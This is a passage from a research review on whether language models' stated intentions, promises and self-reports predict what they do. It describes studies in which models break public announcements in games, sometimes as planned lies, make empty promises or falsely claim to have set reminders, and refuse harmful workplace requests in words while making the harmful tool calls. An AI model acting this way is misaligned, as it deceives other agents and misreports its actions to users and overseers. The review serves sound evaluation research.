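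However, the comparison with the Big Five is somewhat unfair. Each intention questionnaire came in two versions that pushed behaviour in opposite directions, and much of its correlation comes from the difference between them. The Big Five had only one version, so its correlation could not be raised this way. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and defend it by saying that they wanted to test the advantage of asking about a specific behaviour. An intention questionnaire with a single neutral version would show how much of the advantage comes from specific questions and how much from suggesting a policy.

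Asking models the Big Five questions changed their average behaviour a good deal in the same conversation, even though their scores predicted almost nothing about that behaviour.

Both studies also tried personas, which are prompts that describe a character for the model to play. Han and colleagues gave models an agreeable persona to test sycophancy and a self-regulated persona to test risk-taking. They then used logistic regression to measure how well a model's answers, or its behaviour, predicted whether it had been given the persona. A coefficient of β means that an increase of one standard deviation in the predictor multiplies the odds that the model had the persona by e^β.

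With one wording of the agreeable persona, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52 (β = 3.95). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03 (β = 0.03). Other wordings gave coefficients of up to 0.32 for sycophancy, so the persona may have had some effect on behaviour, but it was far smaller than the effect on self-reports. The self-regulated persona made no reliable difference to risk-taking.

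Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 more colourful personas, among them a former Olympic discus thrower and an organiser of paranormal events. Intentions and behaviour might not have matched between conversations because the models lacked a stable identity, which a persona could supply. The personas did make self-reports more stable. The correlation between the intentions a model stated in the two kinds of session rose from 0.53 to 0.67, and for the Big Five trait of openness it rose from 0.01 to 0.61.

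The link with behaviour did not recover in separate sessions. The correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to +0.09, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. None of the nine models that had lost the link regained it. A developer who gives a model a cautious persona and then asks whether it is cautious may therefore get a consistent "yes" that does little to predict how it will act.

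All seven people who wrote *The Personality Illusion* also worked on the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, so neither paper is an independent check on the other. Both were workshop papers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports a related mismatch. Instruction tuning raised models' scores for prosocial values in 11 of 12 questionnaire comparisons, but it had different effects on the values expressed in their generated text.

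### Asked and unasked models in safety tests

There seems to be no published experiment that compares models asked in advance how they would act with models that weren't asked, on a safety-relevant action by an agent such as breaking a rule under pressure or deleting files without permission. One may exist, since new work in this area appears every week, but the closest studies each lack a necessary experimental condition or test something else.

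Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They studied whether an agent still follows the rules when its operator replaces the underlying model but keeps the same instructions and stored memories. In 5,760 runs with three open-weight models, they first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a decision in one of 12 regulated fields, sometimes with a manager pressing it to cut corners, and challenged its choice in a follow-up message.

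All three models said they would comply, but they differed in how often they complied under pressure. Their statements were still in context when they made the decision, so a visible commitment to the rules did not guarantee that a model would follow them. Every run began by asking the model what it would do, so there was no baseline to show whether asking had prevented some violations, caused some or made no difference.

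Some of Kang and colleagues' runs also included a persona with rules such as "Pressure is a signal, not a command" and three memories of having resisted pressure. The persona greatly improved compliance in one model and made little difference in the other two. Unlike the personas in the personality studies, this one contained fairly direct instructions on how to behave, so the improvement could have come from the model following them.

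*Just Do It!?* (2025) tested how often agents that operate a computer pursue a goal regardless of safety or feasibility, with and without an added prompt. Prompting them to consider such factors, or to pause and reflect before each step, reduced this behaviour in most models. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it fell from 84.4% to 44.4%. However, the agents were given instructions rather than asked what they would do. Mehta and Datta used suitable control groups, but their agents answered ordinary questions, and committing to a strategy made no clear difference to accuracy compared with filler.

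In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of three open-weight models to see whether a safety judgement controls the action that follows it. Their scenarios offered an agent a tool call that was possible but against the rules. A model sometimes judged correctly that the call should be blocked but still preferred to make it.

In one experiment, the model's text contained the judgement "BLOCK", followed later by its choice of action. Researchers altered the model's activations just before that word, raising the log-odds of "BLOCK" by between 4.2 and 18.7, but kept the word the same in every run. This hardly changed the model's later preference for the forbidden call, and had no more effect than a random alteration of the same size. Altering the activations at the point of action had a much larger effect. That alteration had the advantage of being closer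 to the choice, but this doesn't affect the comparison with random alterations.

A model's later behaviour may depend more on the text of its earlier statement than on the internal leaning behind it. In a related test, the researchers replaced the model's activations at the judgement with those from a matching scenario under a different policy. In Mistral Small 3.2, this had almost no effect on the action when the written judgement stayed the same, but a strong effect when the judgement changed between "ALLOW" and "BLOCK". This result comes from one model, though, and the statement was a verdict on a particular tool call, which is more specific than an intention to follow the rules.

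## Promises, announcements and instructions to commit

A promise or public announcement is addressed to someone who will act on it, so it might bind a model more strongly than a rating on a questionnaire. Simple games are convenient for testing this because the payoffs show exactly what a player gains by breaking its word.

### A dinner bill and a public announcement

In the diner's dilemma, five people agree to split a restaurant bill equally. Each orders either a cheap dish, which costs 2 and gives enjoyment worth 5, or an expensive dish, which costs 8 and gives enjoyment worth 10. A diner's payoff is the enjoyment minus a fifth of the bill. If one person orders the expensive dish and four order the cheap one, the bill is 16, everyone pays 3.20, and the person who ordered the expensive dish gets a payoff of 6.80.

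| What the other four order | Payoff for ordering cheap | Payoff for ordering expensive |
|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 3.00 | 6.80 |
| All expensive | −1.80 | 2.00 |

A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 3.80 and lowers each other diner's payoff by 1.20, whatever the others order. Five diners who care only about their own payoff therefore all order the expensive dish and end up with 2.00 each, though they would have 3.00 each if they all ordered the cheap dish.

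Now suppose everyone first announces an order in public and then orders in private. The announcements are free and nobody enforces them, so game theorists call them cheap talk. A diner who announces "cheap" can still gain 3.80 by ordering the expensive meal.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models this game and five others, in groups of three to five players. Three of the games offer two options, and in the other three a player picks a number from 0 to 5, such as how many fish to catch in a shared lake. Each game lasted one round. The researchers made up every announcement, including the model's own. In the prompt, they wrote "You publicly announced", followed by an action, and told the model to maximise its payout.

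On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate was between 54% and 68% for eight of the nine models and 29.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B.

For comparison, a player that ignored its own announcement would match it only by chance, because the researchers combined every possible announcement with every situation. It would deviate in 50% of scenarios with two options and 83.3% of those with six, or 66.7% on average over the six games. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly the rate expected of such a player in every game, as if the announcement had not been in the prompt.

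Other models did respond to the announcement. Qwen3-30B always contributed the announced number of tokens to a shared pool, although it got back at most half a token for each one it put in. It may have read the announcement as an instruction, or fallen back on the announced number because it did not work out which contribution would earn it the most. In the El Farol game, going to a bar is fun only if fewer than half of the players go. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its announcement in every scenario with groups of three or four, though there were only 14 of these. Since the prompts differ only in the announcement, the design reveals something like a statement effect, which can be strong, absent or reversed depending on the model and the game.

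### Who gains from a broken announcement

Shi and colleagues sort deviations into four types by their consequences, assuming that the other players do what they announced. Win-win deviations raise the model's own payoff without harming the group, and selfish ones raise it at the group's expense. Altruistic deviations help the group without raising the model's payoff, and sabotaging ones help neither. In scenarios that allowed a given type, the models chose a win-win deviation 72.9% of the time, a selfish one 38.4%, an altruistic one 27.7% and a sabotaging one 19.3%.

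Some of these deviations are hard to object to. In the three-player fishing game, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing if the total catch exceeds 9. If the other two players have announced 4 fish each and the model has announced 2, keeping its word would bring the total to 10, so catching 1 fish instead is better for everyone.

The total rate also doesn't distinguish between opposite kinds of deviation. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish, even after announcing "cheap". Llama-3.3-70B always ordered the cheap dish after announcing "expensive", and mostly did so after announcing "cheap". Both models deviated from their announcements in at least half of the scenarios, but only GPT-5 did so at the other diners' expense.

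The researchers had GPT-5.1 judge whether the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 deviations acknowledged them. In 49.6% of cases the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and in another 4.3% it mentioned the announcement but not the deviation. In 29.8% it acknowledged the deviation in neutral terms. The remaining 16.3% contained explicit words such as "lie" or "break promise", or strategic reasoning about the announcements.

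Shi and colleagues conclude that models usually break promises without acknowledging it in their reasoning. Across all nine models combined, a small majority of deviations went unacknowledged, but this was true of most deviations in only four of the models. The prompt also asked for brief reasoning, so a model's failure to mention its announcement is weak evidence about whether the announcement influenced its choice. Some of the ratings may also be wrong. In one published example, the recorded catch is 5 fish, but the reasoning concludes that 0 is best.

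The researchers expect that models that break an announcement written for them would also break one they wrote themselves. This is doubtful, because a model's own earlier answer can strongly affect its next one. An announcement the model has written and explained may have much more influence than a line in the user's message reporting one.

### Planned falsehoods and changes of mind

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan that included its intended action and announcement. The agents then made their announcements one after another, saw what everyone had announced, and chose their actions in private. Afterwards they learned what the others had done and rated how much they trusted each of them, and the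 next round's prompt included these ratings.

The private plan makes it possible to tell a lie from a change of mind. An agent that announces "cheap" but orders expensive lied if it had planned to order expensive, and changed its mind if it had planned to order cheap. An agent can also announce "cheap" while planning to order expensive, then order cheap after all. It would look honest if only its announcement and its order were compared.

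The table gives results for groups in which all five agents used the same model. Each row covers 1,000 decisions. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses heavily unless at least one player accepts a small loss.

| Game and model | Broke the announcement | Had planned to | Changed course after announcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | 96.6% | 0.1% |
| Diner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | 26.2% | 0.5% |
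| El Farol, Llama 4 Maverick | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.0% |
| Volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 1.3% | 27.9% |
| Volunteer's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.9% | 27.5% | 34.4% |

GPT-5.2 planned nearly all of its false announcements in the diner's dilemma and almost none in the volunteer's dilemma, so its tendency to plan them varies with the game. Changing plans can be sensible, though Shi and colleagues call it "impulsive". The agents see each other's announcements after they plan and before they act, and an agent that learns that three others will volunteer has a good reason not to.

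The plans may not be an independent record of what the models were going to do. The planning prompt had separate questions about the action and the announcement, which may suggest that the two can differ. The plan also stayed in the agent's context when it made its announcement and when it acted. When GPT-5.2 ordered in the diner's dilemma, it therefore had both its private plan and its announcement in context, and its order almost always matched the plan. The plan may have influenced the order, or both may reflect the higher payoff of the expensive dish. Runs without a written plan would help separate these explanations.

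Agents that broke their announcements did not always gain by it or harm anyone. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in the diner's dilemma by announcing "expensive" and then ordering cheap. They averaged 2.99 each, almost the best result that five cooperating diners can reach. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements at a similar rate and got exactly 2.00 each.

In some groups, agents' actions also matched their announcements more often over time, though often because the announcements changed. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma and only 6% in the second. Their payoff stayed close to 2.00, so they were still ordering the expensive dish but had begun to announce it. In the game with the shared pool, their payoffs rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so their average contribution rose from nothing to about two of their five tokens. A falling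 rate of broken promises can therefore mean better behaviour or only more accurate announcements, and an evaluator has to look at the actions to know which.

### Whether an announcement binds

The models also seem to differ in how they treat other agents' announcements. When Shi and colleagues placed one Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents in the diner's dilemma and had it announce first, it earned 0.82 per round on average while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, with more information about the others. A Claude agent among GPT-5.2 agents earned the same 2.00 as everyone else, because all of them ordered the expensive dish.

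The researchers propose that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. If four agents announce "cheap" but order expensive dishes, an agent that believes them and orders cheap helps to pay for those dishes. The prompts don't settle which reading is right, because they describe the announcements and instruct the agents to maximise their outcome, but don't mention any duty to keep one's word. An announcement is usually a commitment among colleagues but may be a bluff among poker players, so models with different training could plausibly interpret the prompts differently.

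The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The payoffs are consistent with the majority always ordering expensive and the Llama agent ordering cheap in about 31% of rounds among GPT-5.2 agents and 52% among Claude agents. But in all-Llama groups, the agents ordered cheap almost every time even though the others announced "expensive", so they were not simply matching what they heard. And when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the gap reversed, and Llama earned 2.85 more per round. A direct test would script the majority's announcements, "cheap" in some runs and "expensive" in others, and check whether Llama's order follows them.

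Neither study includes games without announcements, so neither can show whether announcing changed what the models did. GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish in every round when it played with copies of itself, so announcing "cheap" did not stop it. But nobody knows whether the Llama agents would have cooperated as much, or whether Claude would have contributed less to the shared pool, without announcements.

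### An instruction to commit

In these games, keeping one's word often costs money. Mehta and Datta's agent faced no such conflict, because it gained nothing by abandoning its strategy. In their experiment, Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions by searching for documents and reading them, with ten runs per question in each condition. In one condition, they added an instruction after the third step to "commit to a specific reasoning strategy", state that strategy in the next thought, and not change it or start over. In another they added filler of the same length, and in a third they added nothing.

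To measure how much the ten runs differed, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the number of steps by the mean. They also calculated what share of the runs followed a distinct sequence of actions.

| Measure | Nothing added | Filler | Instruction to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in number of steps | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Distinct action sequences | 0.250 | 0.295 | 0.223 |
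| Correct answers | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that one of them looks significant by chance. Mehta and Datta corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of their three p-values by 3 and the next smallest by 2. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect.) Variation in the number of steps was 28% lower after the instruction than after filler, and this difference remained significant after the correction raised its p-value from 0.001 to 0.003. The variation was also 15% lower than when nothing was added, but this difference was no longer significant after the correction raised its p-value from 0.044 to 0.088. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the instruction and filler.

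The filler may account for part of the 28%, because telling the agent to proceed "in whatever way seems most appropriate to you" and to work at its own pace could make runs vary more. Runs did vary somewhat more after filler than with no added text, though this could be due to chance. The comparison with no added text is therefore the better guide to what the instruction does in practice, and it is not clear from that comparison whether there is any effect.

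The instruction may make runs more alike, but it did not make them more accurate. The agent consistently got four questions wrong without the added text, and it still consistently got all four wrong with it. On questions where variation fell more, accuracy tended to drop slightly. An agent that commits to a strategy early may keep following a mistaken reading of the evidence.

This experiment also can't separate the effect of the agent's statement from the effect of the instruction to follow it. One additional arm could ask the agent to state its strategy without telling it to follow through, and another could tell it not to change strategy but not ask for a statement. If only the second arm reduced variation, the agent would be following an instruction, and stating its strategy would have had no effect.

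### Promises that nothing can carry out

A chatbot that promises "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to do so, because it will not run again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out after the current turn. Some empty promises require a tool the agent lacks, such as email. Others fall due when the agent isn't running, or commit someone else whom the agent can't contact, as in "a colleague will call you back".

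An agent that breaks an announcement in a game could have kept it, and an observer can't detect the break until the agent acts. An empty promise is one the agent has no means of keeping, so an observer can detect it as soon as it is made, from the reply and a list of the agent's tools. Tang and colleagues distinguish empty promises from cases where the agent could have done what it promised, such as those in a 2026 study by Shin, in which systems accept an instruction about how to work and then break it in the same turn.

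Researchers gave four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters 293 requests that invite a promise to do something later, such as remember an allergy for next time. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do later, they failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B.

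OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies, mostly because it told users what it could not do rather than promising to do it. However, it also judged all the replies, including its own. The researchers compared its verdicts on the smaller models with human labels and found that it had counted some acceptable replies as failures. If all such disagreements were treated as acceptable replies, the failure rate for the four smaller models would still be at least 31.5%. Requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands produced failures in 26.2% of replies, compared with 51.7% for requests the researchers wrote from templates.

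Adding a few facts to the system prompt, such as that the model could not act between messages, reduced the smaller models' failures from 45.9% to 25.0%. This suggests that many empty promises come from missing information about the deployment. But when the models had a scheduling tool, the same kind of information did not change their failure rate of about 15%. Sometimes they promised a reminder and never called the tool. A stricter prompt that forbade them to promise anything they had not scheduled reduced failures by 4.4 percentage points, but it also raised by 8.8 points the rate at which they refused requests they could have fulfilled.

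An evaluator who reads "I'll check with a human before I delete anything" needs to know whether the agent can reach a human. If it can't, the evaluator can't tell from the promise whether the agent would have kept it.

### Refusing in words while acting

Words and actions can also conflict within a single session. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models clearly unethical workplace requests, such as setting a recruitment filter to show only men. The models had 21 ordinary office tools, none harmful in itself. The test covered 108 scenarios in five languages, with several kinds of social pressure and two system prompts, for a total of 6,480 trials per model.

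In 16,822 trials, a model called a tool that could change something and filled in at least one meaningful parameter. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as judge, found that 8.57% of these combined a harmful call with a refusal or an ethical objection. In one case, Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that it was illegal. The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Trials with a substantive tool call | Share of these with a refusal or objection and a harmful call | Share of all trials |
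|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 272 | 50.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,603 | 37.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 157 | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,246 | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,815 | 8.8% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3,036 | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so the rate is undefined for them. A model that rarely acts can have a high share from very few cases, which is why the last column matters. Llama 4 Scout ranks highest by share of calls, but Llama 3.1 8B combined refusal or objection with harm more than four times as often overall.

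The exact rates are uncertain because the judge makes mistakes. In a check of 83 Portuguese cases against one human's labels, two-thirds of the conflicts the judge reported were correct, and it missed about one in eight of those the human found. If it makes the same errors in the other languages, adjusting for them gives an overall rate of 12.9%, with an interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of those that came with a refusal or objection changed the company's records, files or settings.

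Some models may have acted first and objected afterwards, because a session could contain several tool calls and the judge read them together with the model's final text. The benchmark therefore shows that a model can refuse in its text and still act, but it can't show how often a model refuses first and then acts.

### Pledges and codes of conduct

Some honesty oaths make people more honest, depending on the wording, so a model might also act better after affirming a code of conduct. None of the experiments above tested this. The closest is *Lumen-bench*, which used two system prompts. One told the model to consider requests carefully, refuse harmful ones and explain why, while the other left this out. Models carried out the harmful request in 2.76% of trials with these instructions and 13.64% without them. But the models never had to agree to the instructions, so the difference measures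 only the effect of being given them.

Testing the effect of a pledge would require comparing models that read and affirm the code with models that only read it. For example, an experimenter could write "I agree to follow this code" into the model's turn in one arm and a neutral "Understood" in the other. The test should use scenarios in which models still often break the code after reading it, since otherwise the pledge would have little room to improve their behavior.

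## What a model says about itself after it has committed

Evaluators also question models after they act. They may ask an agent that broke a rule whether it meant to, or ask a chatbot why it changed its answer. If a model's conduct can change because it said in advance how it would act, these later reports might change too. A model that promised to stand firm might later describe itself as independent-minded, whether or not it stood firm. In the experiments that come closest to testing this, models wrote an essay, chose a number or estimated a quantity, and researchers then asked them about their opinions, choices or reasons.

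### An essay about Vladimir Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against the Russian leader Vladimir Putin and then rate him. They borrowed the method from research on cognitive dissonance. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the view they defended, mainly when they believe they chose to write it.

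In the first experiment, GPT-4o wrote a positive essay about Putin in 50 conversations, a negative one in another 50, and, as a control, an essay about the normal distribution in 50 more. For the Putin essays, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could choose freely which kind to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. They then announced an unrelated task and told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions". It rated Putin's leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision on 7-point scales. Ratings in pilot runs had varied between days and between accounts, so the researchers collected the conversations in sets of three, one of each kind, on the same account and day.

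The researchers combined the four ratings into one score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean score was 1.04 after a positive essay, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after a negative one. The difference between positive and negative essays is a Cohen's d of 3.8, far larger than in experiments with people. The comparison with people is misleading, though, because runs of one model probably vary much less than people do, which inflates d. The raw ratings are easier to interpret, and Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) reports a difference of 1.5 points for overall leadership.

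The second experiment had 900 conversations and added a condition in which the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write one kind of essay. The table shows how many standard deviations the score moved from the matching control group.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Apparently free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Negative | −0.81 | −1.09 |

The apparent choice made the shift about a third larger in both directions, a statistically significant increase. But the shift without a choice was still about three quarters as large as the shift with one, whereas people ordered to write an essay usually change their opinion little or not at all.

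Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift may have nothing to do with human psychology. A positive essay in the context could make positive text more likely afterwards, which they call a context window effect, but they argue that this can't explain why choice matters. They also checked whether GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rated all 600 Putin essays for quality and for how positive they were, and adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has "a functional analog of humanlike selfhood", though they don't claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

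### The essay was still in context

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) disputed this interpretation in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first experiment three times, and in some conversations the user supplied the essay instead of GPT-4o writing it. The ratings still shifted toward the essay's position. This happened in the chat interface, through the API, and when the researchers put the whole exchange into a single block of text that labelled the essay as the user's or the model's.

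The results from Cummins and colleagues make it hard to read the main shift as a sign that GPT-4o was reconciling its opinion with its own conduct, since an essay it had not written was enough to produce the shift. Authorship may still matter, because the model's own essay could produce a larger shift than a supplied one. Cummins and colleagues also did not vary whether GPT-4o had a choice, which Lehr and colleagues consider the most important part of the effect. Cummins and colleagues argue that small changes in wording often have odd effects on language models, and that none of these effects requires the model to have a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated GPT-4o as a person, and say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

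The effect of choice also has a fairly simple explanation. Someone who agrees to praise Putin when free to refuse probably likes him more than someone who is ordered to do it. A model that continues the conversation as a consistent speaker would therefore rate him higher after choosing to praise him. The same explanation fits much of the evidence on repeated answers, and it doesn't assume that the model feels discomfort or has a self beyond the speaker in the text.

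An experimenter could check whether the essays differed by swapping them, so that an essay written under orders follows the prompt that offers a choice, and the reverse. If the prompt still made a difference, the essay's wording could not be the cause. Claude's ratings of a few qualities can't fully rule the wording out. To test the consistent-speaker account, the experimenter could ask for the rating a different person would give and keep everything else the same. On either account, the shift would not carry over to a fresh conversation.

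### Ratings and the states they describe

A rating of Putin can't be compared with anything inside the model that would count as its real opinion. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tried such a comparison for other self-reports, comparing models' ratings of how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were with the estimates of probes. A probe is a simple calculation, fitted to examples, that estimates from a model's activations how strongly a concept is present.

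To make the probe for happiness, for instance, they had a model answer neutral questions under an instruction to be happy and again under an instruction to be sad. The difference between the average activations, after some rescaling, gave a direction v. The probe's score for a token with activations h is

s = h · v

which is larger the further the activations extend towards "happy". The researchers checked the probes in two ways. Pushing a model's activations along the direction made its replies express the concept more strongly, according to another model acting as judge, and replies written under an instruction such as to sound happy nearly always scored higher.

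The researchers studied eight open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9 and output only the number. They averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, so a model equally likely to answer 6 or 8 got a rating of 7. They then removed the question and answer before continuing the conversation.

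After the question, just before the model gave its rating, the probe's score differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its score at the same position in the original conversation, where the user's next message had come instead of the question. The ratings also followed the score after the question much more closely than the score before it. Averaged over the models, a score one standard deviation higher after the question went with a rating 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations higher, depending on the concept, compared with 0.02 to 0.11 for the score before the question. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the probes' scores for the same states before the question fell.

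The ratings do depend on the model's activations, though. When the researchers pushed activations along a probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and concept. But the rating agreed better with its own concept's probe than with any other probe in only 9 of the 32. The models' ratings of themselves were also related to their ratings of the user almost as closely as to their ratings of "the assistant".

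Asking about the length of the last reply moved the probes as far as asking about happiness did, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations in both cases, so the movement does not show that asking about happiness makes a model happier or sadder. All the questions used the same template and asked for only a number, so the switch from conversation to a one-digit answer may account for much of the movement. Martorell and Bianchi also point out that the probes may measure the mood a text expresses, and that a probe read just before the answer may partly pick up the rating the model is about to give.

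They deleted each question before continuing, so their study can't show whether the disturbance lasts or affects what the model does later. It does show that a rating can be a poor guide to the model's state before the question. The same may be true of stated intentions. A model answers "Do you intend to keep your answer?" from its state after reading that question, which may differ a good deal from its state in a conversation where nobody asks.

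### Choices that appear when somebody asks

Reports about past choices have a similar problem. In the guessing game, the model can't be holding a different secret number in each run if the text so far is identical. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made the choice. This is a mistake even when the model always picks the highest-scoring token, because asking about the choice changes the state that produces the answer.

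Shkolnikov asked Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B which of ten numbered options they had secretly chosen, and their answers were spread across all ten. In another version, the text stated "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", and the models gave the stated choice a probability of about 99.9%. They can evidently keep to a secret choice if the context contains one. When he had a model pick an option and left its pick in the conversation, its later answers matched that pick about 99% of the time.

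Luo and colleagues had asked a model about its secret several times during a similar game, and interpreted its changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the models' context contained no secret choice, and almost none when it did. The model in the earlier study may therefore have been making a new choice each time it was asked, rather than revising a belief.

Once a model had picked an option, its explanation supported that option, whichever one it was. If the text had already supplied both a choice and a reason for it, the model gave that reason. An agent that breaks a promise could likewise make up its explanation afterwards to fit what it did.

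One independent researcher ran the experiments on two models, but the argument about identical text holds for any ordinary language model. A model could still lean towards an option before it names one.

### Answers that settle before the model writes them

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured such a leaning directly in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* They asked the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 whether the sum of four numbers was even. It had to reply in five lines and give its verdict, "yes" or "no", only at the end. At every token before the verdict, they calculated how likely the model was to complete the text with each answer:

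δ = S(yes) − S(no)

Here S is the logarithm of the probability of an answer, so δ is the log-odds of "yes" when only these two answers count. An answer has settled at the first token where δ favours the eventual verdict by at least 2 (a probability of 88%), as long as δ doesn't switch to the other answer before the verdict appears. For example, if δ is 0.5, −0.3, 1.2, 2.4, 1.9 and 3.1 at six successive tokens and the model then writes "yes", the answer settled at the fourth token, three tokens before the verdict.

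In the real runs, the verdict appeared after about 43 tokens on average, and the answer had settled about 17 tokens earlier. This gap was similar when the researchers reworded the prompt or replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative". It was 31 tokens in a different task, which involved comparing two sums, so the answer usually settled soon after the model began to write. In eight runs of that task, the model settled on a wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before giving it.

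The method can identify the settling point only once the verdict is known, and the result depends on which words the researchers count as answers. The main runs always used the highest-scoring token, so they don't show how stable the leaning would be with random sampling. Altering the model's activations shifted δ but did not reliably change the verdict, so δ may not measure what controls the answer.

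These findings are compatible with Shkolnikov's. The four numbers in the question determine whether their sum is even, so the model can work out the answer before stating it. In the guessing game, nothing in the text would lead the model to hold one number in one run and a different number in the next. Zhang and colleagues measured the leaning from the model's state at the time rather than from what it said later. A model's claim that it had made up its mind before it answered is not enough on its own, but evidence of this kind could support it, at least for simple questions and over a few dozen tokens.

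Neither study shows that a model can hold an intention for hours without writing it down. An advance statement such as "I will ask before deleting anything" leaves text that the model can use later. If the model afterwards reports that it had always meant to ask, an evaluator should check whether the statement was in its context, because the model may be repeating it rather than remembering an intention.

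### Words that somebody else wrote

Researchers can insert a forced answer to see how a model reports on words it did not choose. The model may reject the words if it detects the insertion, but if it treats them as its own, they could influence its later self-descriptions just as a freely chosen answer would.

In Anthropic's introspection experiments, first published in 2025 and described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers wrote a word into a Claude model's reply and asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that. The model typically answered, correctly, that it had not. The researchers then repeated the test, but added the pattern that represents the inserted word to the model's activations at an earlier point. The text of the conversation was the same, but the model was now more likely to say that it had meant the word.

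The timing of the alteration mattered. In Claude Opus 4.1, adding the pattern after the inserted word did not reduce how often the model called the word an accident. The researchers also ran a control to check that the effect depended on a pattern related to the word and not on disturbing the model in general. They interpret these results to mean that the model uses its earlier internal activity to judge whether it was already inclined to say the word.

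If this is right, a model's report about its intention can depend on more than how well a word fits the visible conversation. This is stronger evidence of access to internal states than the essay experiments provide, because there the researchers changed only the text. But the model's new claim was false, since the experimenters had written the word. A model can therefore draw on its internal states and still be wrong about what caused its output.

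A model's denial isn't conclusive either. Martorell and Bianchi cite work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) on a related task, in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices. The models' internal activity could show that they had detected the concept even when their written answers denied it.

A later paper, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), studied longer insertions. It concludes that models with post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, recognise and react to text they generated themselves. In one test, the system prompt told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its response. The model had to finish the answer, look for signs such as an abrupt change of style or an opening it would not naturally choose, and judge whether researchers had written the start.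 Any careful reader could use the same signs, so a correct judgement would show that Llama can recognise its usual style, but not necessarily that it has access to an earlier intention.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models with several versions of the question. One version asked only whether the model had written every word of its earlier turns, while another explained that somebody might have tampered with the conversation. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the success rates on inserted and genuine text, so a model that always claims the text as its own scores 50%, the same as guessing. The study compares the models using the question that produced their best detection. Its scores therefore indicate what the models can detect when asked, and the models may detect less in an ordinary conversation.

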